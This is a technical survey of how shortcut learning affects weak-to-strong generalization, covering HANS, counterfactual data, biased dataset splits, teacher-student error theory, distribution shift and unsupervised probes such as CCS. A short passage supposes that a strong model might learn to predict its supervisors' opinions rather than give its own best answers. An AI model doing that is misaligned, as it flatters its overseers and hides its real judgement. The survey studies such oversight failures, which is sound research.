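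### HANS

Researchers build a challenge set to test whether models use a suspected shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI predict entailment whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. They found 2,158 training examples that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. They built the HANS challenge set to test three versions of the rule. For each version, the table gives an example that conflicts with the rule and shows BERT's accuracy on examples that agree with it and on examples that conflict with it.

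| The premise is taken to entail | Premise | Hypothesis | Agreeing | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete phrase or clause in it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

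HANS contains 30,000 such pairs generated from 30 templates, half of them agreeing and half conflicting. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's ordinary test set but averaged only 12% on the conflicting examples. Three older models scored between 1% and 11% on each type of conflicting example. Guessing would give 50%, so these scores are evidence that the models consistently followed a wrong rule, not just that the examples were hard. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they were about equally accurate when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it wasn't (77%).

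BERT got almost every HANS example right after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to its training data. But the improvement didn't always carry over to sentence types they left out of the added data. In one experiment, they kept passive sentences that don't entail the hypothesis but left out those that do, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors". BERT's accuracy on the missing type fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently learned that a passive premise means no entailment, which is another shortcut.

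### Training on edited examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected enough edits to train models on them. Crowd workers rewrote negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative, changing no more than necessary. For SNLI, they rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis so that the pair fitted each of the other two labels. A dataset that combines such edits with the originals is called counterfactually augmented data.

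A small neural network that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.0% on the original SNLI pairs and 15.4% on those with rewritten premises. This drop is almost exactly what we would expect, because the network's answer stays the same when only the premise changes. If its answer was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both new pairs, and if it was wrong originally, which happened 31% of the time, it is right for one of the two, which gives an expected accuracy of 15.5%. BERT saw both sentences and trained on all of SNLI, but its accuracy still dropped from 90.4% to 54.3%.

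BERT scored 64.6% on the rewritten premises when its 8,300 training pairs included edits, and 44.6% when it trained on the same number of unedited pairs. On the original test, including edits lowered its accuracy from 77.8% to 73.5%.

This remedy won't transfer easily to weak-to-strong training because it depends on correct labels. A teacher that follows a shortcut would give an edited example the same label as the original. Adding edited examples to the student's half of the data would then give the student more evidence for the shortcut. Researchers could add them to the teacher's half with correct labels, but that would test a better teacher.

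### Splitting an existing dataset

Contrast sets and challenge sets take expert work to build. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) describe an automatic alternative that uses a dataset's own examples. They sort the examples into "biased" ones, which a shortcut probably solves, and "anti-biased" ones, which it probably doesn't. They then train the model only on the biased examples and test it only on the anti-biased ones.

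They tried three ways of finding the anti-biased examples. Two pick the examples that are hardest to learn, either for a normal model or for one that sees part of the input. The third groups examples that a trained model represents similarly and picks those whose label is unusual for their group. With the third method, RoBERTa-large had these accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary test, full training | Anti-biased test, full training | Anti-biased test, biased training |
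|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 90.4% | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| QQP | 92.0% | 73.5% | 31.3% |
| ANLI | 55.4% | 44.3% | 12.3% |

Removing the same number of random examples hardly changed the results, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the drop. But unusual examples may be difficult or mislabelled for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and removing them also leaves the model with fewer hard cases to train on.

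The researchers also tested these models on HANS. RoBERTa-large got 56.5% of the conflicting examples right after full training on MultiNLI, but 2.9% after biased training. Biased training lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test by only about two points. Two models can therefore score almost the same on an ordinary test set and still differ greatly on conflicting examples.

Putting back a fifth of the removed examples restored about half of the lost accuracy on the anti-biased tests. Two methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts gained less than two points when they had only the biased data. Such methods may therefore help little when a teacher follows a shortcut, because its student also gets no correct labels for examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

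### Newer models

The results from 2019 and 2020 are weak evidence of what current models can do. RoBERTa-large already did far better on HANS than BERT. BERT remains a common test case, and in *UNMASK* (2026) it averages between 1% and 10% on the three types of conflicting example after ordinary fine-tuning. The best debiasing method there raises this to between 19% and 55%, with large differences between training runs.

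*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests larger models by deleting all the nouns from the sentences. The table shows how much of its above-chance performance each model kept. RTE is another natural language inference dataset.

| Model | MultiNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 48% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 37% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 17% | 23% |

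On MultiNLI, the fine-tuned model depended least on the nouns, as one would expect if it had learned the dataset's artifacts. But the models ranked differently on RTE, and on ANLI they depended on the nouns almost equally. A model may also do well without nouns because it has memorized the example or because the remaining words still justify a guess.

Today's strongest models would probably do well on the HANS sentences if asked about them directly, though this experiment didn't test them on HANS or on contrast sets. But a weak-to-strong experiment depends on what a model learns from fine-tuning on faulty labels. The same pretrained RoBERTa-large scored either 56.5% or 2.9% on the conflicting examples, depending on its training data.

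### Faulty edits

Some edits don't change the correct answer as intended. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examines restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion of the food or the service. In a sample of 529 edits, which deliberately included many failures, other workers judged that 89 hadn't changed the label they were supposed to change. A filter using two AI judges rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the successful ones.

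Edits can also leave artifacts. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell edited film reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. On SNLI, BERT was little or no better at this than always giving the more common answer. A simple word-based classifier trained only on edited reviews scored 91.2% on other edited reviews but 58.3% on originals. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that minimal edits tend to be simplistic. In some settings, training on freer, machine-written rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than training on hand-made edits did.

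### More than one shortcut

A challenge set covers only the shortcuts its makers thought of, and a model can improve on one shortcut while doing worse on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) shows this with composite pictures of cars, in which both the background and a second object usually match the type of car. With ordinary training, accuracy dropped by 14.6 points when only the background was unusual and by 11.3 points when only the second object was. A training method that used labels for the backgrounds reduced the background drop to 4.2 points but increased the object drop to 26.9.

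Alavi (2026) uses a simplified linear model in *Peel, Don't Whack* to explain how this can happen. Each cue adds its weight to the correct answer if it agrees and subtracts it if it conflicts, and the model is right if the total is positive. Suppose the intended concept has a weight of 2, the background 2 and the object 3. When only the object conflicts, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the model is right. If training removes the background shortcut, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the model is wrong, although it gives the object no more weight than before. The worst case, in which both cues conflict, improves from −3 to −1. A student that has dropped one of its teacher's shortcuts could therefore do worse on a challenge set for another shortcut.

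Benchmarks for shortcuts also disagree about which methods work. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the results of 22 training methods. The method that did best on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, was second-worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. The researchers propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

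- Ordinary training does much worse on some groups of examples than on others.
- Different methods get different scores.
- The benchmark ranks methods more like benchmarks where the shortcut causes similar difficulty than like other benchmarks.

MultiNLI met the first two but not the third. That result is uncertain because the researchers measured difficulty with BERT for language and an image model for pictures, and they note that the two measurements aren't comparable. The disagreement is still a reason to test a weak-to-strong method on several shortcuts before concluding that it works in general.

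### How to report a weak-to-strong result

Burns et al. and EleutherAI scored their models on held-out examples from the same datasets they trained on. A more informative report would give teacher, student and ceiling accuracy, along with performance gap recovered (PGR), separately for examples where the shortcut agrees with the correct label and examples where it conflicts.

Published figures for BERT and RoBERTa-large show how much this could matter. In the next table, BERT stands in for the teacher, RoBERTa-large with biased training for the student, and RoBERTa-large with full training for the ceiling. This isn't a real weak-to-strong experiment, because the "student" learned from correct labels. The MultiNLI scores also come from slightly different test sets.

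| Test | "Teacher" | "Student" | "Ceiling" | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, ordinary test | 84.1% | 88.4% | 90.4% | 0.68 |
| HANS, agreeing | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| HANS, conflicting | 12.0% | 2.9% | 56.5% | −0.20 |

Judged by the first row alone, the student recovers two thirds of the gap, but it does worse than its teacher on the examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

Other results would call for other interpretations. In this table of invented accuracies, each group of three gives the teacher, student and ceiling in that order:

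| Agreeing | PGR | Conflicting | PGR | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 93, 96 | 0.5 | 30, 60, 80 | 0.6 | The student relies on the shortcut less than its teacher does |
| 75, 93, 95 | 0.9 | 70, 40, 80 | −3.0 | The student has adopted a shortcut that its teacher hardly used |
| 95, 96, 97 | 0.5 | 20, 20, 80 | 0 | The student has kept its teacher's shortcut |
| 70, 80, 90 | 0.5 | 68, 78, 88 | 0.5 | The gain has little to do with this shortcut |
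| 97, 98, 99 | 0.5 | 10, 12, 14 | 0.5 | All three models follow the shortcut |

The last two rows have the same PGRs but opposite meanings, so the report has to include the accuracies. In the last row, the ceiling model has also learned the shortcut, so its accuracy doesn't show what the strong model could do. Researchers could train a second ceiling model on data in which the shortcut is right only half the time.

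Researchers should select conflicting examples with a rule about the wording, or with a separate model that sees only part of the input. If they instead pick the examples that the teacher gets wrong, the teacher starts at 0%, and a student that guesses between two labels will seem to have gained 50 points. Conflicting examples may also be harder in themselves, and human scores on both groups would help show whether they are.

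Small test sets also make PGR imprecise. BoolQ's contrast set has 339 edited examples, so an accuracy of 71% has a margin of error of about five points, and more if mistakes cluster within sets. If the teacher and the ceiling are ten points apart, an error of five points in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. HANS is much larger, but its conflicting examples come from only 15 templates, and BERT's accuracy ranged from 0% to 50% across them. Results for each template would show whether a gain depends on a few sentence types.

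Researchers could start with existing contrast sets and challenge sets for some of the original benchmarks. The contrast sets for BoolQ and MC-TACO already suit yes-or-no judgements. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, while ANLI has three. Researchers could still use HANS to test students trained on ANLI by counting both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment, as McCoy and colleagues did when they tested three-label models on HANS. PAWS would be less useful as a challenge set in these experiments, because the models train on it and can learn from its examples that shared words don't guarantee shared meaning.

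## What happens when the shortcut is known and its strength is varied?

When researchers build a shortcut into a dataset, they know which examples it gets right, which nobody knows for certain on an ordinary benchmark. They can also choose how many examples conflict with the shortcut in the teacher's data, the student's data and the test set. Liu and colleagues did this with images and compared the results with a mathematical model of the same setup.

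### Three mixtures of examples

Their running example is telling cows from camels. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. These agreeing examples form the majority group, and conflicting ones, such as a cow in a desert, form the minority group. The share of minority examples can differ in three places:

- $\eta_\ell$ in the labelled data that train the teacher
- $\eta_u$ in the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student
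- $\eta_t$ in the test data

When minority examples make up half of the data, the background does not predict the animal. A test set with $\eta_t = 0.5$ is therefore balanced, and one with $\eta_t = 1$ contains only minority examples.

The mathematical model has two kinds of feature. The *core feature* is a long list of numbers that determines the correct answer, as the animal's appearance does. The *group feature* is a short list of numbers that depends on whether the picture is typical. Each model receives the core feature both alone and multiplied by a few group features. The products represent the background, since the animal and the picture's typicality together determine the background.

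The teacher and student are both linear regressions. The correct answer depends only on the core feature, so a perfect model would give the products no weight. But the teacher learns from a limited number of noisy labels and gives the products some weight by chance. The student then learns from the teacher's predictions, using no more group features than the teacher and usually fewer.

### The two error formulas

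Liu and colleagues derive the average squared error of each model for very large datasets. The formulas below leave out a factor common to both, the variance of the label noise times the number of core features per labelled example:

$$\text{teacher} = p_T + \frac{(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\,\|\mu_T\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

$$\text{student} \approx 1 + \|\Xi\|^2 + \frac{\|(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T + (\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

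Here $p_T$ is one more than the number of group features the teacher uses. The distance between the two groups is $\mu_T$ in the teacher's group features and $\mu_S$ in the student's, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within a group. The matrix $\Xi$ measures how much the two models' group features overlap, and is zero if those features are unrelated. The student's formula omits a term that becomes negligible when unlabelled data is plentiful.

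The first part of each formula is error from noisy labels. It is smaller for the student because the student filters out mistakes that depend on group features it doesn't share with its teacher. The second part comes from differences between the mixtures. For the teacher, it depends only on how the training mixture differs from the test mixture. For a student whose group features are unrelated to the teacher's, it reduces to $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\|\mu_T\|^2/\sigma^2$, which depends on how the student's training mixture differs from the teacher's.

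This happens because a regression is most accurate near the average of the data it was fitted to. A student that can't represent the teacher's group features inherits the teacher's error at the average of the student's data. If both datasets have the same mixture, the averages coincide and the inherited error is smallest. But a student with exactly the same features as its teacher copies it completely and does not improve on it.

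### A gain that turns into a loss

Suppose 40% of the teacher's data are minority examples and the test set is balanced. The teacher uses one group feature, so $p_T = 2$, and the squared distance between the groups is 20 times the variance within them. The student has plenty of unlabelled data, and its group features are unrelated to the teacher's.

The teacher's error is 2 + 0.1² × 20 = 2.2. If the student's data also contain 40% minority examples, its error is 1 + 0 = 1, less than half the teacher's. If they contain only 10%, its error is 1 + 0.3² × 20 = 2.8, more than the teacher's, and more unlabelled data wouldn't help. With these shares, the formulas predict that the student will do worse than its teacher whenever the squared distance is more than 12.5 times the variance.

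These formulas have a problem, however. The error on a balanced test, with half its examples from each group, must be the average of the errors on the two groups. In this example, the teacher's formula gives 5.2 for a test of only majority examples and 9.2 for one of only minority examples, which average to 7.2, but it gives 2.2 for the balanced test.

The derivation treats the group feature as a single bell curve whose center moves with the minority share. It omits the extra spread that comes from having two separate groups, using $\eta^2\mu\mu^\top$ where a mixture of two groups gives $\eta\mu\mu^\top$. The paper's simulations match its formulas, perhaps because the simulations also draw the feature from a single bell curve.

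The next table compares the gains from the published formulas with gains recalculated to include the missing spread. The recalculation isn't in the paper. It keeps the paper's other approximations and assumes that the student's own features don't separate the groups. The test is balanced. A positive gain means the student has the lower error.

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Gain, published formulas | Gain, recalculated |
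|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 40% | 10% | −0.60 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 5% | 5.05 | 5.15 |
| 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 3.08 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5% | −3.05 | 0.33 |

In both columns, the gain shrinks when the student's mixture differs from the teacher's. The losses disappear in the recalculation, and under its assumptions no pair of shares between 0 and 50% produces a loss. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect smaller gains from mismatched data, but weaker reason to expect the student to perform worse than its teacher.

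Matching the student's mixture to the teacher's isn't always best either. If the student's group features separate the groups strongly and overlap with the teacher's, the best mixture moves towards the test data's mixture. In one set of simulations where the teacher's data contained 10% minority examples, the best minority share for the student's data rose from 10% to 34% as the groups moved further apart in the student's features.

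The theory also covers only one kind of gain. In *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk about this work, Lei distinguishes two reasons why a student might beat its teacher. The student may know something that the teacher doesn't, or it may make better use of limited data. Only the second reason applies here, because both models could represent the correct answer exactly. With unlimited labelled data, the teacher would ignore the background. But more data of the same kind might not stop a model from relying on the word "never" when the word is easier to learn than the meaning of the sentence.

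### Four sets of pictures

Liu and colleagues then tested the prediction on four image datasets. They made the last one by pasting cats and dogs into indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Minority share in the original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% |
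| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |

In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 1,057 waterbirds are on water and only 56 on land. The test sets were balanced.

Five pretrained image models (ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE) made ten possible teacher-student pairs. In each pair, the more accurate model on a given dataset was the student, so a model could be a teacher on one dataset and a student on another. The researchers froze the pretrained models and trained only a final classification layer. They measured the gain as the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, not as PGR.

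When the teacher learned from the original, biased data and the student's data had the same bias, the average gain was positive on all four datasets. The average gain in worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group a model handles worst) was also positive on the three datasets where the researchers could define groups. The gains were a few percentage points.

They then made the student's data more balanced while the teacher stayed biased. Many people would expect this to help, but the average gain shrank. The teacher and the test hadn't changed, so the student itself had become less accurate. With a balanced teacher the opposite happened, and students gained more as their data became more balanced. The table shows how many of the ten pairs followed each pattern:

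| Dataset | Balanced teacher, gain grew: average accuracy | Worst group | Biased teacher, gain shrank: average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

The pattern is more reliable for balanced teachers (36 of 40 comparisons of average accuracy) than for biased ones (32 of 40).

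Balancing the student's data can backfire because it makes more of the teacher's labels wrong. In the extreme case, the teacher labels every bird by its background. On data with the original mixture, 95% of its labels are right, so a student that learns to recognize birds will disagree with only 5% of them. On balanced data, half of the labels are wrong, so recognizing birds matches them no better than guessing, while the background matches all of them. Real teachers are less extreme, so the effect is weaker.

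### What the pictures imply for ordinary benchmarks

Liu and colleagues don't draw this inference, but their results suggest that the usual design of experiments like those of Burns and colleagues may be unusually favorable to the student. Splitting one benchmark into random halves gives the teacher's and student's data nearly the same mixture. In both the theory and the image experiments, similar mixtures tend to produce the largest gains. A human supervisor's habits come from other experience, and the material that a future system needs help with may have a different mixture. Gains from random halves could therefore be too optimistic even if no student in the experiment uses a shortcut.

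The students improved on balanced tests, where following the background doesn't raise accuracy, so the shortcut alone can't explain those gains. Their improvement on the worst group supports this. The students apparently relied on the background less than their teachers did, and in that case an ordinary benchmark understates the gain.

The theory gives a rough idea of how much an ordinary benchmark understates the gain. If all three mixtures are the same, as on an ordinary benchmark, the gain in the earlier example is 1.0 however rare the minority is. With a minority share of 5%, the same two models show a gain of about 5 on a balanced test. The recalculation gives nearly the same figures, so the flaw in the formulas barely affects this comparison. The comparison assumes that the student's group features are unrelated to the teacher's.

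Neither inference necessarily holds for language models. Frozen models with a trainable final layer are close to the linear regressions in the theory, so the agreement between theory and experiment is weak evidence about how models behave when fine-tuning changes all their weights. Oh and colleagues note that most theoretical explanations of weak-to-strong gains concern linear models or similarly simplified settings. A background is also physically separate from the bird in front of it, whereas a word like "never" is both a clue to the label and part of the sentence's meaning. Later experiments add artificial shortcuts to language tasks, which tests more directly whether the inferences apply to language models.

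### Retraining on confident examples

When the mixtures differ, Liu and colleagues recommend training the student a second time:

1. Train the student on the weak labels as usual.
2. Keep only the examples on which the student is most confident.
3. Retrain the student on the weak labels for these examples, using a loss that punishes disagreement less severely.

The loss is called generalized cross-entropy:

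$$L = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6 under ordinary cross-entropy but about 1.4 under this loss with $q = 0.7$. This loss therefore pushes the student less strongly toward wrong labels to which it gives very low probability.

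The researchers tested two kinds of mismatch: a biased teacher with balanced student data, and a balanced teacher with biased student data. Average accuracy improved over ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the three exceptions all had a biased teacher. The average relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. (A 10% relative improvement would raise an accuracy of 70% to 77%.) Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 21%, and by 32% when the teacher was biased.

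The method also beat Burns and colleagues' confidence loss on Waterbirds. Its relative improvement in average accuracy was 5 to 6 percentage points larger in both settings.

To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers removed one part at a time. The table gives the range across datasets of how many points of average accuracy each removal cost:

| Setting | Ordinary loss instead | All examples kept |
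|---|---|---|
| Biased teacher, balanced student data | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Balanced teacher, biased student data | 1.0 to 3.5 | 2.8 to 5.0 |

With a biased teacher, the choice of training examples mattered much more than the choice of loss. The examples the student was confident about came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all of them had correct weak labels. Selecting them shifted the balanced data back toward the group mixture in the teacher's training data. The student did better on minority examples after retraining on fewer of them, because the teacher had mislabelled the discarded ones most often.

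This is useful, but it differs from recognizing and correcting a teacher's mistakes. It also depends on the student being less confident where its teacher is wrong. A student that has fully adopted the teacher's shortcut would also be confident on conflicting examples, so the selection would keep their wrong labels.

The size of the improvement may also be overstated. The researchers searched over up to 14 combinations of settings for the new method, while ordinary training had no such settings to choose. They say they set aside part of the balanced test data for validation when needed. If they used it to choose the settings, the method benefited from balanced, correctly labelled examples, which a real supervisor might not have.

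### Teachers in unfamiliar territory

The teacher's data can differ from the student's in more ways than the proportion of one group. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on data from one source and had them label data from another. Their motivating example is a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

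The first experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 19 versions with different kinds of image corruption. The student recovered much of the gap on the uncorrupted images, but it performed worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 corrupted versions.

The next experiments used three datasets with natural shifts. The tasks were to identify animals at new camera locations (iWildCam), detect tumors in tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17), and classify satellite images from a different period (FMoW). The teacher was AlexNet, an early image network, and the student was DINO, a much stronger model.

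| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

By these figures, PGR was about 0.61 on ImageNet, while the reported average across the three shifted datasets was 0.018. The ceilings show that the strong model could learn two of the shifted tasks almost perfectly and the third fairly well, so the weak labels were the main obstacle. But the tasks themselves also differ from ImageNet, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference in PGR the shift caused. The corrupted images are better evidence about the shift's effect because they contain the same objects.

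The results on text were less alarming. With product reviews from new reviewers, PGR stayed between 0.11 and 0.50 for three pairs of models. When a teacher trained on one medical exam labeled questions from another, PGR was about 0.18 for each of two students. For the smaller student, that was a gain of only 0.3 percentage points, from 25.7% to 26.0%.

The researchers also trained teachers on which chatbot replies people found helpful, then used them to label which replies were harmless. PGR was 0.22, compared with 0.23 for teachers trained on harmlessness. Students in the shifted text experiments generally had more training data than those in the unshifted ones, which probably hid some of the damage from the shift.

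These shifts can expose a shortcut, for example if a teacher has learned to recognize one hospital's staining method, but they can also just make the pictures harder to read. Jeon and colleagues didn't try to separate the two effects. Their results are still a reason not to assume that a PGR measured on random halves of one dataset will hold when the teacher works on unfamiliar data.

As a remedy, they used several teachers and let the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student first trained on examples where all the teachers agreed, then learned the teacher weights and its own parameters together. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, even though it was trained without ground-truth labels. With three teachers, average PGR on the shifted images rose from 0.018 to 0.16.

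In the main experiments, the teachers differed only in their random starting points. A shortcut they had all learned would survive the first stage of training, because the teachers would agree on the conflicting examples. For shifted data, *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses a model's internal activations to estimate which weak labels are correct. This doesn't depend on disagreement between teachers, but the estimates have to remain accurate on the new data.

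### Can a strong shortcut help?

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) found that students did better when the shortcut was more common in their data, although the results above might suggest the opposite. The students were very small language-model-style networks, and the reason for the effect was different from the one in the image experiments.

Each example was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network had to classify their sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. In the list 3, 8, 14, 2, 5, the sum is 32 and the largest number is 14, so the shortcut gives the right answer. If the last number is 6 instead, the sum is 33 and the shortcut fails.

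They varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut worked, and trained each network from 30 random starting points. A run counted as a success if the network ever classified all 2,048 conflicting test examples correctly. These are the success rates for the smallest and largest networks:

| Share of agreeing examples | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
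|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The small network kept relying on the shortcut when the shortcut usually worked. The larger one learned the shortcut first and then often learned the real rule. Chou and Hoang attribute this to what they call shortcut saturation. Once the network handles the examples where shortcut and rule agree almost perfectly, those examples have little further effect on its weights, and the conflicting examples, which it still gets wrong, drive the training. With 90% agreeing examples, the conflicting ones had about 17 times as much influence at the end of training in the larger network. With balanced data, the two kinds had equal influence, and the network learned neither a strong shortcut nor the rule.

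The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational, as Chou and Hoang acknowledge. Success could also be temporary. With stronger regularization, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small, 21 of 30 runs of the larger network succeeded at the 90% setting, but 15 of those later fell back towards the shortcut. Larger networks also didn't do better on every task. On a task that required finding the remainder after dividing the sum by three, with a shortcut again based on the largest number, the best one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer network in 27%.

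These experiments also had no weak teacher, and every label was correct. The proposed mechanism requires conflicting examples whose labels contradict the shortcut, because only those can push a network away from it. A teacher that always follows the shortcut would provide no such labels, but the mechanism could still operate if the teacher labeled some conflicting examples correctly. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with weak labels and varying how often the teacher follows the shortcut.

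## Without reliable labels, do models find the intended concept or the most salient one?

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak supervision can work when the intended concept is already salient to the strong model, because training then changes the model very little. By the same reasoning, if another feature is more salient and fits the labels nearly as well, the strong model may learn that feature instead.

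The supervisor's opinion could be a salient feature. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, but the student models in their experiments had no special practice in predicting a smaller model's answers. A future model trained on human labels might find it easier to predict its supervisors' answers than to give its own best ones. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic.

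### Evidence for the salience hypothesis

Burns and colleagues tried to make a task more salient without using labels. Before training student models on chat preferences, they trained the models to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. The result fits the hypothesis, but the replies also differ in length and style, so it isn't clear which features became more salient.

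Burns and colleagues found that their linear probes improved after training on weak labels. They compare this with earlier work on misleading cues, in which models fine-tuned on biased labels gave very biased answers but represented the intended concept surprisingly well. A concept can therefore become more salient, as measured by linear probes, without determining the model's answers.

Awano and Suzuki (2026) formalize the hypothesis in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, an input is a vector in $d$-dimensional space, and the right answer depends on a single direction in that space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller, $s$-dimensional subspace, but the student must still find the direction within it. They prove that weak labels let the student find it with a number of examples that grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, regardless of $d$.

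The proof assumes that the teacher has found almost exactly the right direction and that nearly all the training inputs lie in the right subspace. It doesn't guarantee that the student's error will be lower than the teacher's. Under these assumptions, it explains how weak labels can draw out a concept the student has partly learned, but it doesn't cover a teacher whose labels also fit a shortcut.

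### What a method finds when it has no labels

Unsupervised methods show what a model's own tendencies produce, because there are no labels to correct them. A well-known example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It presents each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations. It then trains a probe to convert the activations into two probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimizing

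$$L = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second makes the probe confident. The hope was that few features other than truth would behave this consistently.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, it could output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the others. Both terms of the loss would then be zero. Because the loss does not favor truth over other such properties, the result depends on which feature the probe finds most easily.

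They showed this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the unsupervised probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes had learned to tell the two words apart instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion.

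More recent methods look for consistency across a whole dataset. Wen and colleagues search for a logically consistent set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Fine-tuning on these labels matched fine-tuning on correct labels for judging math solutions and common misconceptions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the supervision in such methods is already present in the pretrained model's expectations. That would explain why Wen and colleagues' method succeeded on these tasks but failed to discover a preference for poems about the sun.

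### The methods in the 2026 stress test

Canavan and colleagues built datasets on which the intended concept is not obviously the most salient one. They tested these methods with Llama 3.1, mostly the version with 8 billion parameters:

- Zero-shot prompting compares the probabilities that the model gives to a positive and a negative answer.
- Random few-shot prompting adds examples with random labels to the prompt.
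- Bootstrapped few-shot prompting adds examples that the model labelled itself, and repeats the labelling several times.
- A random probe measures the activations along a randomly chosen direction.
- CCS trains a probe with the loss above.
- PCA (principal component analysis) uses the direction along which the differences between the "yes" and "no" activations vary most.
- An easy-to-hard probe learns from correct labels on a much simpler task, judging which of two numbers is larger.
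- A combined probe learns from the CCS loss and the easy task together.
- Ensembles add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, weighted by how well each agrees with the rest or how well it does on the easy task.

For comparison, they also trained a probe on correct labels and gave the model correctly labelled examples in its prompt.

The researchers set up the unsupervised probes using information that a real user wouldn't have. They chose which layer of the model to read based on how well CCS did on unmodified math problems, and they used correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

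### Features unrelated to correctness

The first test used pairs of solutions to GSM8K's math word problems, one right and one wrong. The method had to pick the right one. The researchers added a feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair, so the feature was unrelated to correctness.

| Added feature | What the researchers changed | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
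| Sycophancy | The prompt mentions a professor who gave the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra or altered punctuation, such as exclamation marks | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

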